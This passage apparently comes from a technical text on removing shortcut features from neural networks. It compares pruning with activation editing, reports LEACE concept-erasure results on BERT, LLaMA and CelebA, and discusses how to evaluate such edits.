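Editing has the clearest advantage over pruning when individual neurons respond to both features but the features have distinct directions. Deleting the most patch-focused neurons of a ResNet-18 raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC by 3 points, while muting autoencoder features in a ResNet-50 raised it by 41 points. The gap is large, although the networks and the versions of the dataset also differ. If each feature had its own neurons, pruning would work as well as editing, without the risk of estimating a contaminated direction. If the two features share a single direction in a layer, neither method can separate them there, so the edit has to be made earlier in the network.

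Having plenty of balanced data also reduces the need for an edit, because the last layer can be retrained on that data directly. Erasure is more attractive when labels are scarce or when several classifiers will use the same activations.

Average accuracy can hide the main risks of editing a network. An evaluation should check accuracy in both the majority and minority groups, because erasure on skewed data harms the majority first. Swapping the background behind the same bird shows whether the network has stopped using the background or now uses it as evidence for the opposite class. Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the same edit to a classifier that never used the shortcut, which the edit should leave unchanged.

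Refitting the classifier after an edit can bring some of the bias back. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations, then tested a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They measured how much more often it recognised a profession correctly for one gender than for the other. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women across all professions together, so the averages can still differ within a profession.

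As with pruning, a random edit of the same size is a useful control. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Erasing the same part-of-speech information with a method that ignores correlations between neurons raised it to 3.24, so even with a random control, the apparent importance of a concept depends on the method used to remove it.

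Finally, nonlinear computations may still be able to use an erased concept. In the CelebA experiments by He and colleagues, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attribute in new images after LEACE, scoring 0.54–0.55 on the same scale as before, but small nonlinear networks scored 0.86–0.90. This matters little if only a linear classifier follows the edit. If the edit comes earlier in the network, the remaining layers may be able to recover the shortcut.
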